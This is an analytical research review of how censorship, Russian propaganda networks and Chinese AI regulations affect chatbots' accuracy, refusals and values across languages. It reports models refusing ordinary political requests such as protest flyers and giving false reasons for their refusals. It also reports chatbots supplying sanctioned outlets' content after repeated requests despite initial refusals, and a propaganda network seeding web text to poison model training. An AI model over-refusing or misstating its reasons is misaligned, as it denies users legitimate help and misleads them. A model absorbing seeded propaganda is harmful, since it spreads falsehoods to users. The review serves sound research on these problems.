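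A void around an invented event also differs from one that censorship creates. Independent outlets don't report the capture of Volnoye because, according to GDI, it didn't happen, but they may miss a real strike in a closed Russian town because the local journalists have fled. A chatbot that casts doubt on any claim without independent coverage would do well on GDI's questions, but it would also cast doubt on the real strike if only one activist had written about it. Testing how blocking affects accuracy would require questions about real events that censors suppressed.

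### Sanctioned outlets on request

In June and August 2026, RSF asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian state outlets to test whether they would provide it despite the European Union's ban on those outlets. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) quotes RSF's finding that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok produced "comprehensive summaries", with links and verbatim excerpts, and did not consistently mention the sanctions. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that some did so after opening web pages stating that the outlets were under sanctions.

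Meta AI refused every time. Google's Gemini and Mistral's chatbot Vibe resisted at first but complied after repeated requests. This suggests their makers relied on the models to refuse rather than on a technical block, since asking again would not normally get past a block on a site's address.

RSF's test shows how a chatbot can get around a national block by fetching a page from RT's blocked site through a server elsewhere and passing on the text. In principle, a reader in Russia who managed to reach the same chatbot could use it to read Mediazona. RSF's testers asked for the outlets' news, so the result doesn't show that chatbots offer RT's news to people who ask about something else.

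### Did the Pravda network groom the models?

In March 2025, NewsGuard accused the Pravda network, a Russian operation, of corrupting chatbots on purpose. The alleged strategy, which researchers call LLM grooming, is to publish large amounts of text so that models will train on it or find it by search. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and its presence in Common Crawl grew rapidly in the months after March 2025. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time.

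There is some evidence that the network's owners intend this. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". However, Dougan had an obvious reason to impress the officials, and Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, points out that the network's sites have no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. Because the sites serve human readers so badly, its researchers think the network may have been built for language models. But cheap, automated sites are often badly made, and the owners could also be trying to influence search rankings.

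Alyukov and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from NewsGuard about whether the strategy works. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 English yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site.

Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to produce Pravda links across all types of question, but the links appeared only for narrow claims. Three questions concerned well-known stories that journalists had widely debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers linked to Pravda. Five questions were based on obscure Pravda stories, such as one about 13 American biological laboratories in Armenia, and produced 20 links in 160 answers. Another five came from NewsGuard's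 report and produced 14 links in 160 answers. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because they find nothing better, not because the network has manipulated them.

This is good evidence that the network had not overwhelmed reliable reporting on major topics. It is weaker evidence against grooming in general, because flooding the web would probably work first on topics with little other coverage. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network targeting these data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies and translates pro-Kremlin material of every kind. That is evidence against careful targeting, but a network that publishes so broadly will fill some voids anyway, and its owners may not care which ones.

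Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link to do so. The other 17 must have some other origin, such as different websites, something the model learned in training, or a wrong guess. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 but never linked to a Pravda site. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links but rarely supported the claims. Gemini's answers also differed in 17% of comparisons between repeated runs, against 3% to 4% for the other chatbots, which fits guessing better than a firmly learned falsehood.

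Removing a source can also leave its material available elsewhere. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda directly in March 2025 and began citing the network's posts on the Russian social network VK. Copilot still produced many Pravda links in April, so the change can't have been complete.

The two sides are closer than their headlines suggest. *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, by NewsGuard's co-chief executive Crovitz, blamed gaps in reliable coverage as early as 2024. In June 2025, *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) described Russia, China and Iran as exploiting such gaps. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void artificially. A government creates one when it drives independent outlets out of business, whether or not it intends to affect language models.

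### Why the audits disagree

NewsGuard's 33% and the later 5% come from tests only about six weeks apart, so changes in the chatbots are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Unlike NewsGuard, Alyukov and colleagues included easy questions, but that can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the five questions they took from NewsGuard, the rate on those questions would have been 13%, less than half of NewsGuard's.

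The wording of the prompt probably matters more. Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral questions and told the chatbot to explain its answer and list its sources, which may have made it more likely to check the facts. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group, tested the effect of wording with 300 queries in five languages. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports that almost a fifth of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. According to the Odessa Journal, the share was about 25% for malicious prompts, which try to get the chatbot to support a false claim, and just over 10% for neutral ones.

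The studies also tested different chatbots, and some chatbots do much worse than others. NewsGuard averaged results from ten, while Alyukov and colleagues tested four. NewsGuard's figures for individual chatbots are imprecise. In August 2025, Mistral repeated false claims 36.67% of the time, which matches 11 answers out of 30, so one answer would change the rate by more than three points.

Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard did have a separate category for debunking. Gizmodo's full breakdown for March 2025 is 33.55% repeated, 18.22% no answer and 48.22% debunked. The complaint must therefore be about how NewsGuard sorted individual answers, which outsiders can't recheck because NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or its coding rules.

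| Test | Questions | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | Repeated the claim | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 neutral questions, some easy | Supported the claim | 5% |
| The same test | The same questions | Linked to a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Neutral to malicious, in five languages | Cited a source linked to the Russian state | Almost 20% |
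| GDI, October 2026 | Topics without mainstream coverage | Repeated the claim, even with a caveat | 70% and 71% |
| The same test | The same questions | Presented the claim as true | 20% and 34% |

These rates can't show a trend because each test counts something different. NewsGuard's regular audits don't show a clear trend either, because NewsGuard changes the claims it tests to follow the news. In January 2026, 11 chatbots tested on ten false claims repeated them more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

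In a more recent experiment, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on false narratives spread by foreign states. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly pushed back and did better than traditional search engines. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the chatbots but still rejected the falsehoods more often than not. So a chatbot can repeat some propaganda and still leave its users better informed than a list of search results would.

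### Accuracy in Chinese, Russian and Persian

In a 2026 test, NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims favouring China 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English. Models also express more favourable opinions of China in Chinese, but the gap in false claims may have a different cause, because these chatbots were searching the web.

One of NewsGuard's Mandarin questions asked how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. DeepSeek said more than a third of the population, citing the Mandarin site of Russia's Sputnik. Microsoft's Copilot repeated the same false claim from AmigoNews, an English-language site in a network of fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls. A chatbot answering in Mandarin can evidently draw false claims from English pages, so better Chinese-language sources alone would not have prevented Copilot's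 mistake.

The audits above are weak evidence of what a Russian speaker would see. Alyukov and colleagues asked questions only in English, which they describe as the Pravda network's key language. Questions in Russian would bring up different pages, including state outlets that write for a domestic audience and exiled outlets that report on the same events. The exiled outlets could make answers in Russian more accurate than answers in English on subjects the foreign press ignores. Asking the same 13 questions in both languages would be a simple way to test this.

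None of the error rates above is specific to Persian. Gazzetta's audit measured whose account an answer favoured, but an answer can challenge the government and still give the wrong date or an invented death toll. It is also an open question how accurately models answer in Persian from memory, without web search.

The protests of January 2026 would be a demanding test, because the authorities cut the country's connection while they were happening. Witnesses could publish little at the time, and a model whose training data ends before 2026 can learn about the protests only through search. Foreign-funded Persian outlets probably provide enough text about events that made international news, but an arrest in a small town is more likely to have little written about it. A useful test would ask models in Persian and English, with web search on and off, about local events that researchers have since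 verified. It would count omissions separately from false statements, and it would accept a range of answers for death tolls, since researchers are unlikely to agree on a single figure.

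## Rules and refusals in models built under censorship

Blocking affects a model only through the text its developer can collect. China also regulates developers directly, with rules on what they may train on, which questions their chatbots must refuse and which they must answer. A model built under these rules may avoid a subject even if its developer had plenty of text about it.

### China's rules for developers

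In July 2023 China issued its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which require such services to uphold "core socialist values". The text is fairly abstract, and developers learn what it means in practice when they register a model, as Bit Wise explains in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Developers submit their keyword lists, test questions and data-labelling rules, and the authorities then run their own tests before the public can use the model.

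A technical standard sets out the checks. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The current version, GB/T 45654, is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which has been in force since 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped to draft it. A companion standard, GB/T 45652, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), took effect on the same day and covers training data in more detail.

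Both are recommended standards, so they are not legally binding. Bit Wise, writing about a 2024 draft of the service standard, thought it might become binding in practice, because developers use it to prepare their registration documents. CSET's translators are less sure that the stricter parts can be enforced while Chinese AI companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

A binding rule on training data took effect on 15 July 2026, but it applies to a narrower group of services. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, Article 11 of the new measures on human-like AI requires data for both pretraining and fine-tuning to conform to core socialist values. The measures cover AI companions and other services that offer continuing emotional interaction. They exempt customer service, question answering, work assistants and education, unless these also involve such interaction.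 A company that uses one model for both a companion and an ordinary assistant would probably prepare a single corpus that satisfies the stricter rule.

### The 5% limit on illegal content

Under the service standard, a developer must check a random sample from each source before collecting its data. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not collect from that source. The developer must check again after collection and discard any source that fails.

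The phrase covers 29 kinds of risk, including discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. The first group, violations of core socialist values, includes pornography and violence as well as incitement to subvert the state and "harming the national image". A gambling site and a dissident magazine could therefore both fail the test. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, an introduction to the draft data standard, describes safety under the standard as including censorship of text that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light.

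Because the limit applies to a whole source, it can exclude text that nobody objects to. Suppose an exiled outlet has published 1,000 articles and a checker objects to 60 of them. That 6% exceeds the limit, so the developer also loses the other 940, even if they are about football or house prices.

But a source can be a domain name, a data supplier or an entire open dataset. If the developer downloads a large dataset that contains the outlet's articles, the 5% limit applies to the whole dataset, which could easily pass. The developer must still filter out the 60 articles, but can keep the other 940. The rule therefore affects a developer that crawls the web itself more than one that relies on ready-made datasets.

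The result also depends on the sample size, and neither standard sets a minimum. A site should pass if 4% of its pages break the rules. But with a sample of 100 pages, there is about a 21% chance of finding six or more bad ones and rejecting the site. With 1,000 pages, the chance of a wrong rejection falls to about 5%.

After these checks, the developer must filter all the data using keywords, classifiers or human reviewers. The table lists the main tests in the service standard.

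| What is tested | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | None given | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
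| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

Under the standard, a corpus of 100 million documents could pass the human check with up to 4 million unacceptable ones, though these might breach copyright rather than contain political criticism. The data standard is stricter about fine-tuning data, which should contain no known risks after filtering.

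Keyword filters could also remove text that supports the government. A filter that deletes every page with a dissident's name would remove official denunciations along with sympathetic biographies, leaving the kind of gap that Yang and Roberts suspected in Baidu Baike.

The data standard also requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, and text in one language counts as a type. Taken literally, this rule would limit a Chinese corpus to 100 sources and exclude small independent outlets. Web corpora draw on far more sites than that, so developers presumably count a whole crawl or dataset as one source.

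### Blocked websites under the old and new standards

Clause 5.1(d) of the 2024 TC260 document barred developers from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws, regulations and policies. On a strict reading, a Chinese developer could not train on even harmless Wikipedia articles, because China blocks the site.

Neither the requirements of the service standard now in force nor the data standard has such a clause. A blocked site can therefore qualify as a source if it stays under the 5% limit and does not forbid collection through robots.txt, which developers must obey.

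It is unclear how much this changed in practice. A developer that already excluded blocked sites might keep doing so to be safe, and a Chinese company still needs a way through the Great Firewall to crawl them. The old clause also referred to blocked information rather than blocked sites, so some developers may always have used copies from elsewhere. Comparing the share of Wikipedia text in Chinese developers' corpora before and after November 2025 would help, but companies seldom publish those figures.

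Both standards allow foreign text, including text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, if developers combine it with a reasonable proportion of domestic text. Neither gives a figure, so an English-heavy corpus might pass or fail depending on which official reviews it.

Enforcement is uneven too. Developers do the tests themselves, and Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies may conceal training data that breaks the rules. Alibaba has asked regulators to relax controls on training data and rely more on controls on model output. If officials find models' answers easier to check than their training data, companies have more reason to work on the answers.

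### Why a compliant model can't simply refuse

China's rules require a developer to have at least 500 test questions that its model must refuse and another 500 that it must not refuse. The second set must cover the country's political system, beliefs, image, culture, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects.

A chatbot that refused every question about Chinese politics would therefore fail the standard. It has to answer some of them without harming the national image, and the easiest way to do that is to give answers that are positive or incomplete. The standard does not require omissions, but it gives developers a reason to prefer them.

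Provincial regulators often expect higher scores than the standard requires, according to NetEase, a company that sells compliance services. NetEase recommends a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%, and 5,000 to 10,000 test questions on general safety instead of the standard's minimum of 2,000.

Developers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and update it every week. They can use the list to filter users' questions and the model's answers as well as training data. A chatbot can therefore stop discussing a newly sensitive subject within days, long before anyone trains a new model.

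### Refusals and omissions in 14 models

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of such behaviour. The researchers asked 14 models, in the six official UN languages, to "tell me about" 2,371 political figures, and used 156,486 of the answers. The models came from the United States, France, Israel, China and Russia. One of the 14 was Google's Gemini with its default safety filters on, listed separately from a Gemini model with most filters off.

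Noels and colleagues sorted refusals into three types. In an error refusal, the service returns an error message. A canned refusal is a fixed text that appears repeatedly for different people. A generated refusal is any other refusal the model writes. They assume that the first two types come from a filter outside the model and the third from fine-tuning. This seems right for errors, but a model can also learn a fixed text during fine-tuning, so a canned refusal is weaker evidence of a filter.

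Only 3.3% of answers were refusals, but they were unevenly spread. Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, and most often when the person was born in Russia. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to a search page. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. DeepSeek declined to discuss Liu Xiaobo, as did three Chinese chatbots in RSF's test.

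Noels and colleagues conclude that censorship is aimed mostly at the provider's home audience. The pattern is clearest in the two Russian models, which refused more often both in their home language and on questions about people from their home country. DeepSeek and Qwen also refused more questions about people from their home country, but the language in which they refused most often was Arabic. Gemini with its filters on refused most often on questions about people from the United States and other developed countries. Many of the other models showed no clear home pattern, so the conclusion fits the most striking cases better than the whole group.

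Some of the refusals are also doubtful. An AI judge labelled the answers, and when Gemini replied that there were two famous people called Michael Collins, the judge counted that as a refusal. Other models replied that they did not know the person, which could have been true, especially for minor politicians.

Omissions are harder to measure because someone has to decide what a complete answer would contain. Noels and colleagues used the models' own answers as the standard. If at least 80% of the models that described a person mentioned a war crime, for example, the researchers counted its absence from another model's answer as an omission. They applied the same test to human rights and the UN's development goals, and counted missing praise as well as missing accusations.

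Baidu's chatbot Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but omitted a lot about them. One would expect this from a developer trying to pass both halves of the Chinese refusal test, though Noels and colleagues did not test this explanation. Anthropic's Claude and YandexGPT also had high omission rates. All three gave shorter answers than average, which left less room for any kind of information.

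The results for China are especially weak. The models' answers about crimes met the 80% agreement threshold for only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born people, so one person changes a model's omission rate by 11 percentage points. Most of the 14 models are Western, so the consensus is largely Western. If a Chinese model describes a general differently from American models, the cause may be censorship or a different view of the general.

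Russia can influence its developers without a training standard like China's. Sberbank, which makes GigaChat, is majority state-owned, and Russians can be prosecuted for what they post about the war, so the company has good reason to make its chatbot avoid risky subjects. Governments have this kind of influence over the developers of "sovereign" models, which a country builds and runs itself. But Noels and colleagues did not trace any Russian refusal to a law or an order, and their study cannot show how an Iranian model would behave, because it included none and Persian isn't a UN language.

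### Telling a gap from a learned refusal

If a chatbot won't discuss a massacre, the cause could be missing text in the pretraining corpus, a refusal learned in post-training, or a filter the company applies to the model's inputs or outputs. Researchers can partly separate these causes by changing one at a time.

The filter is the easiest to isolate because some developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, so anyone can run a model on another computer without the company's filter. In a comment on Bit Wise's article, one reader described DeepSeek's own service starting an answer on a sensitive subject and then deleting all of it. Evidently the model produced the text and something else removed it.

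Running the model elsewhere does not remove all the censorship, however, because part of it is in the weights. IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), a summary of an article in East Asia Forum, reports that DeepSeek's R1 refused or deflected about 85% of prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics. It also reports that censorship persists when people run DeepSeek's open models privately.

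Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that a model leaves 85% of questions unanswered on the company's service and 60% when run privately. It then answers 15% on the service and 40% privately, so the service's filter stops 25 out of every 40 answers, or 62.5%. Subtracting 60 from 85 gives a difference of only 25 percentage points, which greatly understates the filter's effect.

Comparing a base model, which has had no post-training, with the finished model can help separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. A researcher could give the base model the opening of an encyclopedia entry on the 1989 protests and see whether it goes on to describe the killings in Beijing. If it does and the finished model refuses, the refusal was introduced in post-training. If the base model continues with vague or invented events, the pretraining corpus was probably missing material on the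 protests.

In this test, a correct continuation shows that the model learned the facts, but a poor one may only mean that the researcher chose an unhelpful opening. Newer web corpora also contain chatbots' answers, so a base model can pick up refusals before any post-training. Many companies don't release base models, so researchers can't run the test on their models.

A third approach is to compare the same model's answers in different languages. Noels and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ahmed and Knockel, *The impact of online censorship on LLMs*, which found that even Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in simplified Chinese, but not in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A company rule against a topic would normally apply in both scripts, so this result suggests that the avoidance comes from the text the models learned from. It is not conclusive,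 because post-training examples may also differ between the two scripts.

In the study of political figures, GPT-4o and Claude also refused more often in Chinese than in the other UN languages. Neither model comes from a Chinese company, so China's standard can't be the direct cause. The extra refusals could be an indirect effect of Chinese training text, or the developers may have done less to correct unnecessary refusals in Chinese.

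The cause is harder to infer from accuracy. IANS also mentions research in which Chinese models answered 145 questions about Chinese politics less accurately than foreign models, refused more often, and gave shorter answers. The errors could come from gaps in the corpus or from developers training the models to give official answers that are wrong.

### Western models and criticism of repressive leaders

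In July 2026 the Associated Press reported that chatbots, including American ones, were reluctant to criticise repressive leaders. The report was based on *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board tested ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*.

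The Board asked the models for protest flyers and poems criticising governments and their leaders. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that strongly protect free speech and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) lists Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States among the first group and Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey among the second. Claude agreed to write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand.

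DeepSeek alone can't explain the 20-point gap. If each of the ten models counts equally, a single model that refused every request about restrictive countries and none about other countries would add only 10 points.

The Board sent its requests in English from Australia, mostly to servers in the United States, so local law is an unlikely reason for the refusals, and the refusals do not depend on asking in the language of a censored country. The differences Waight and colleagues found between Chinese and English answers are therefore a separate result, even if the two share some causes.

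One possible cause is caution about safety. A model trained to avoid harm may refuse to make a protest flyer because handing one out is more dangerous in Riyadh than in London. The answers to the opinion questions fit this explanation, since the models were more likely to advise against protesting restrictive governments and often mentioned legal and physical danger rather than approval of the government. But a poem about a king carries less risk for a user in Australia, and Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's ban on insulting the monarchy when it refused to make a flyer.

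A model's explanation for refusing is not reliable evidence of why it refused. Some models claimed a general policy against criticising named world leaders, then wrote the requested flyer about Trump or Charles. The Oversight Board says it cannot determine the cause, which could be training data, alignment training, deliberate restrictions or a combination. The Board used only a few prompts, so the difference between 14% and 34% may not hold for other kinds of political writing.

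### WanJuan and China's plans to export data

China could also influence foreign models by supplying their training data. *China's propaganda is already shaping what AI tells the world*, a Christian Daily International article summarising an August 2026 New York Times report, gives the example of WanJuan, a large dataset from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The dataset covers subjects such as history, law, medicine and current events, and its makers designed it to align with "mainstream Chinese values". It is available in Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese.

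The laboratory helped draft the TC260 document, so it knows the official rules well, but this does not show how much propaganda WanJuan contains. Aligning a dataset with official values could mean adding Party articles, removing criticism, or removing pornography and gambling, and each would affect a model differently. A dataset with no state news could still leave out the 1989 protests.

The evidence that the Chinese government wants to export data is stronger than the evidence that WanJuan has changed any foreign model. China's National Data Administration plans to make the country a leading data exporter by 2028, and in July 2026 Beijing promised to share data with dozens of developing countries. Commercial and technical motives are also plausible, because good text in Thai or Vietnamese is valuable to anyone building a model.

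Developers can also get text in all six of WanJuan's languages from FineWeb2, so WanJuan may be only one of several sources they use. It would matter more to a small company that used it as its main source and didn't check what was missing. Researchers could match WanJuan's Chinese text against scripted newspaper articles, as Waight and colleagues did with CulturaX. They would have to translate the scripts before doing the same with the Russian text.

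## Wider values, and what alignment training changes

The makers of WanJuan designed it to fit "mainstream Chinese values", a phrase that could cover family life and religion as well as the Communist Party. A censor who removes writing about strikes or gay people also removes opinions about work, obedience and sex. If models took their moral views from the text that remains, their answers in Chinese, Russian and Persian should differ from their English ones on much more than politics. Researchers have found differences, but most are hard to connect with censorship.

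### Putting a survey to a model

The usual test uses questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people about religion, authority, gender roles and many other subjects. Its latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). For example, a researcher asks the model a question in Russian and compares its choice with the answers people gave in Russia.

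Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, used a score that shows whether a change of prompt brings a model closer to a population:

directional alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

Here B is the model's answer in English with no country mentioned, R is its answer to the changed prompt, H is the distribution of human answers, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. If the English answer is 0.30 away from Russian respondents' answers and the Russian answer is 0.25 away, the score is 0.05. If the Russian answer is 0.35 away instead, the score is −0.05. An answer can therefore change a lot and still score zero or less.

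Survey questions don't suit models perfectly. When *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) asked GPT-4 about leisure, the model rated it either very important or not at all important, depending on whether it answered as a person or as an AI that needs no leisure. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) also checks whether a model's answers to different questions are related in the way people's are. People who agree with one statement tend to agree with certain others, and a model could match a country's average on every question without having that pattern.

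### Languages with more text

*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* reported an early result about the amount of text in a language. Researchers asked GPT-4o to answer 94 survey questions as a citizen of a given country, in a language of that country. They used 21 pairs of countries and languages, including Russian and Persian. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the national average by at least half of that average.

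The logarithm of the number of websites in a language accounted for 44% of the variation in error rates for GPT-4o, and 72% for the older GPT-4-turbo. These are correlations, and the researchers did not control for national wealth or for cultural similarity to rich countries. Their definition of an error is also stricter when the national average is low. On a ten-point scale, an answer of 3 counts as an error if the average is 2, but an answer of 5 does not if the average is 8.

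The model did worst on Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan. Freedom House rates all of these except Nigeria "not free". The researchers suggest that censored text may be a poor guide to what people in such countries believe. But they used Hausa, Shona, Amharic and Tajik for these countries, and each language accounts for 0.001% of websites or less, so a lack of text alone could explain the errors.

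The researchers left Mandarin out of the main results because they considered Chinese web text too distorted by censorship, propaganda and spam, and because the survey in China had omitted many questions. In an earlier analysis, Mandarin and Indonesian had the highest error rates of the languages with plenty of text. Indonesian had the same share of websites as Mandarin, and Indonesia has no equivalent of the Great Firewall, so the comparison weakens the case that censorship caused Mandarin's high error rate. The researchers also later abandoned the scoring method used in that analysis.

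### Answers in Chinese, Persian and Russian

*LLMs and Cultural Values* covers all three languages. It put survey questions in 11 languages to ten models from American, French and Chinese developers, then correlated their answers with those of people in each country. The correlations use 23 questions on subjects such as religion, work, science, abortion and homosexuality. A correlation of 1 would mean a model's answers rose and fell from question to question exactly as people's did.

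| Language of the questions | Correlation with people in the matching country | Correlation with Americans | Correlation with the matching country when told to answer as someone from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Persian | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Russian | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| English | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

When asked in Chinese, Persian or Russian, the models gave answers far closer to those of Americans than to those of local people. Their answers matched Russians' answers less well when the questions were in Russian (0.23) than when they were in Hindi (0.41).

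Censorship need not be the cause of these poor matches. Answers in Brazilian Portuguese correlated with those of Brazilians at only 0.36, and answers in Hindi with those of Indians at 0.25. The DeepSeek and Alibaba models also behaved much like the Western ones, giving fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on matters such as social tolerance. The models' correlation with Americans fell only from 0.82 when the questions were in English to 0.78 when they were in Chinese. It should have fallen much further if Chinese text had given the models a distinctly Chinese outlook.

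The effect of language varied by subject. The models' answers about the importance of religion and the acceptability of casual sex differed between languages roughly as people's answers differ between countries. People in different countries disagree strongly about homosexuality, but the models rated it highly acceptable in almost every language.

Newer models also answer differently in different languages, but the change usually does not bring their answers closer to those of the people who speak the language. Wedgwood and colleagues put 101 questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in seven languages, including Russian and Chinese. Changing the language moved GPT-5.4's answers by 0.137 on average, but their distance from the language's speakers hardly changed (0.337 before and 0.341 after). For Qwen, that distance grew from 0.311 to 0.345.

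A developer's home country didn't help much either. When asked to predict how a person from Russia would answer, YandexGPT-5-Lite scored 0.010, below all four of the larger models. When told to answer as a Russian, it did slightly better than GPT-5.4 and Qwen. The Yandex model has only 8 billion parameters, so its size may matter more than its origin.

In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, the journalist Piper (2025) used questions closer to what people ask chatbots. She asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model 15 questions in six languages, including Chinese. In every language, the models strongly disagreed that a son's education should come before a daughter's. They also gave consistent advice to a woman whose husband had hit her.

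Protest was an exception. When a user wanted to attend a demonstration, DeepSeek reassured them in English but tried to dissuade them in Chinese. ChatGPT was willing to give protest advice in both languages. Both models' developers have access to Chinese web text, so DeepSeek's own training is a more likely cause of the difference than the Chinese language itself.

Piper also noticed that Claude sometimes reasoned in English before it replied in another language. This would limit the influence of Chinese text on its answers, but it can't remove all of it, since Waight and colleagues found that newer models were more favourable to China when answering in Chinese. Survey questions may also hide some of the variation. Piper found more differences in open-ended answers than in answers to agree-or-disagree questions, and the tests of political slant mostly used open-ended answers.

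### Moral reasoning and its sources

A model might also reach different moral judgments in different languages without adopting local values. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open models on moral dilemmas in six languages. One set of dilemmas came with judgments from native speakers of each language. The models matched those judgments best in English, scoring 0.75 out of 1, compared with 0.62 in Chinese and 0.57 in Russian.

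The reasons the models gave were more alike than their judgments. In a closer analysis, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-27B most often reasoned from consequences in Chinese, Russian, English, Arabic and Spanish. Answers in Chinese and Russian also showed no special regard for authority. In English, Russian and Chinese, the models were less likely to approve of an action when the description contained more words associated with authority.

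Farid and colleagues then searched the training data of OLMo-2, an open model, for phrases from its answers. About 89% of the web pages that matched its Chinese answers were in Chinese, and the share was higher for Russian. Farid and colleagues conclude that a model can draw on local text without adopting local moral values. The language of the matching pages is weak evidence for this, because a Chinese phrase can hardly match anything except Chinese text. They also acknowledge that a matching page did not necessarily cause the answer.

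Work on Persian has concentrated on manners and customs. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) tested models on customs such as *taarof*, a form of politeness in which a guest may refuse an offer twice before accepting. Six models tended to approve of behaviour when its description mentioned a custom, even if the behaviour broke the custom's rules. The researchers attribute this to Persian news and social media, which usually mention these customs in a positive context. If they are right, one-sided coverage can teach models to approve of something without understanding it, and state media could have the same effect on political subjects. But they inferred the cause from the models' mistakes and did not test it by changing the training text. *We Politely Insist* (2025) describes evaluations of Persian cultural norms as limited in scope and method.

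The largest study of real conversations, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026), measured a different kind of value. It covered 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. After adjustment for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, Claude showed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most concern for accuracy in English and Russian. These differences could affect how harshly Claude judges a business plan, but they are little guide to its views on authority or religion. Anthropic does not know the cause and suggests uneven training data as one possibility. The Decoder points out that a Claude model labelled the values, which is another limitation.

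### Matching the culture or matching the censor

Censorship makes it hard to know what Chinese opinion is, and so hard to bring a model's Chinese answers closer to it, as these results might suggest developers should. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 people support a government policy and 40 oppose it. Every supporter writes a page about it, but only 10 of the opponents dare to. Support then appears on 60 of the 70 pages, or 86%. If 10 opponents also tell an interviewer that they support the policy, a survey finds 70% support. A model that matches the survey would overstate support, and one that matches the text would overstate it more.

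Even the 60% would not measure what people would think without censorship. Some supporters might have changed their minds if they had read the reports the government removed. Nobody can survey the population as it would have been with a free press, so a developer cannot measure this target directly.

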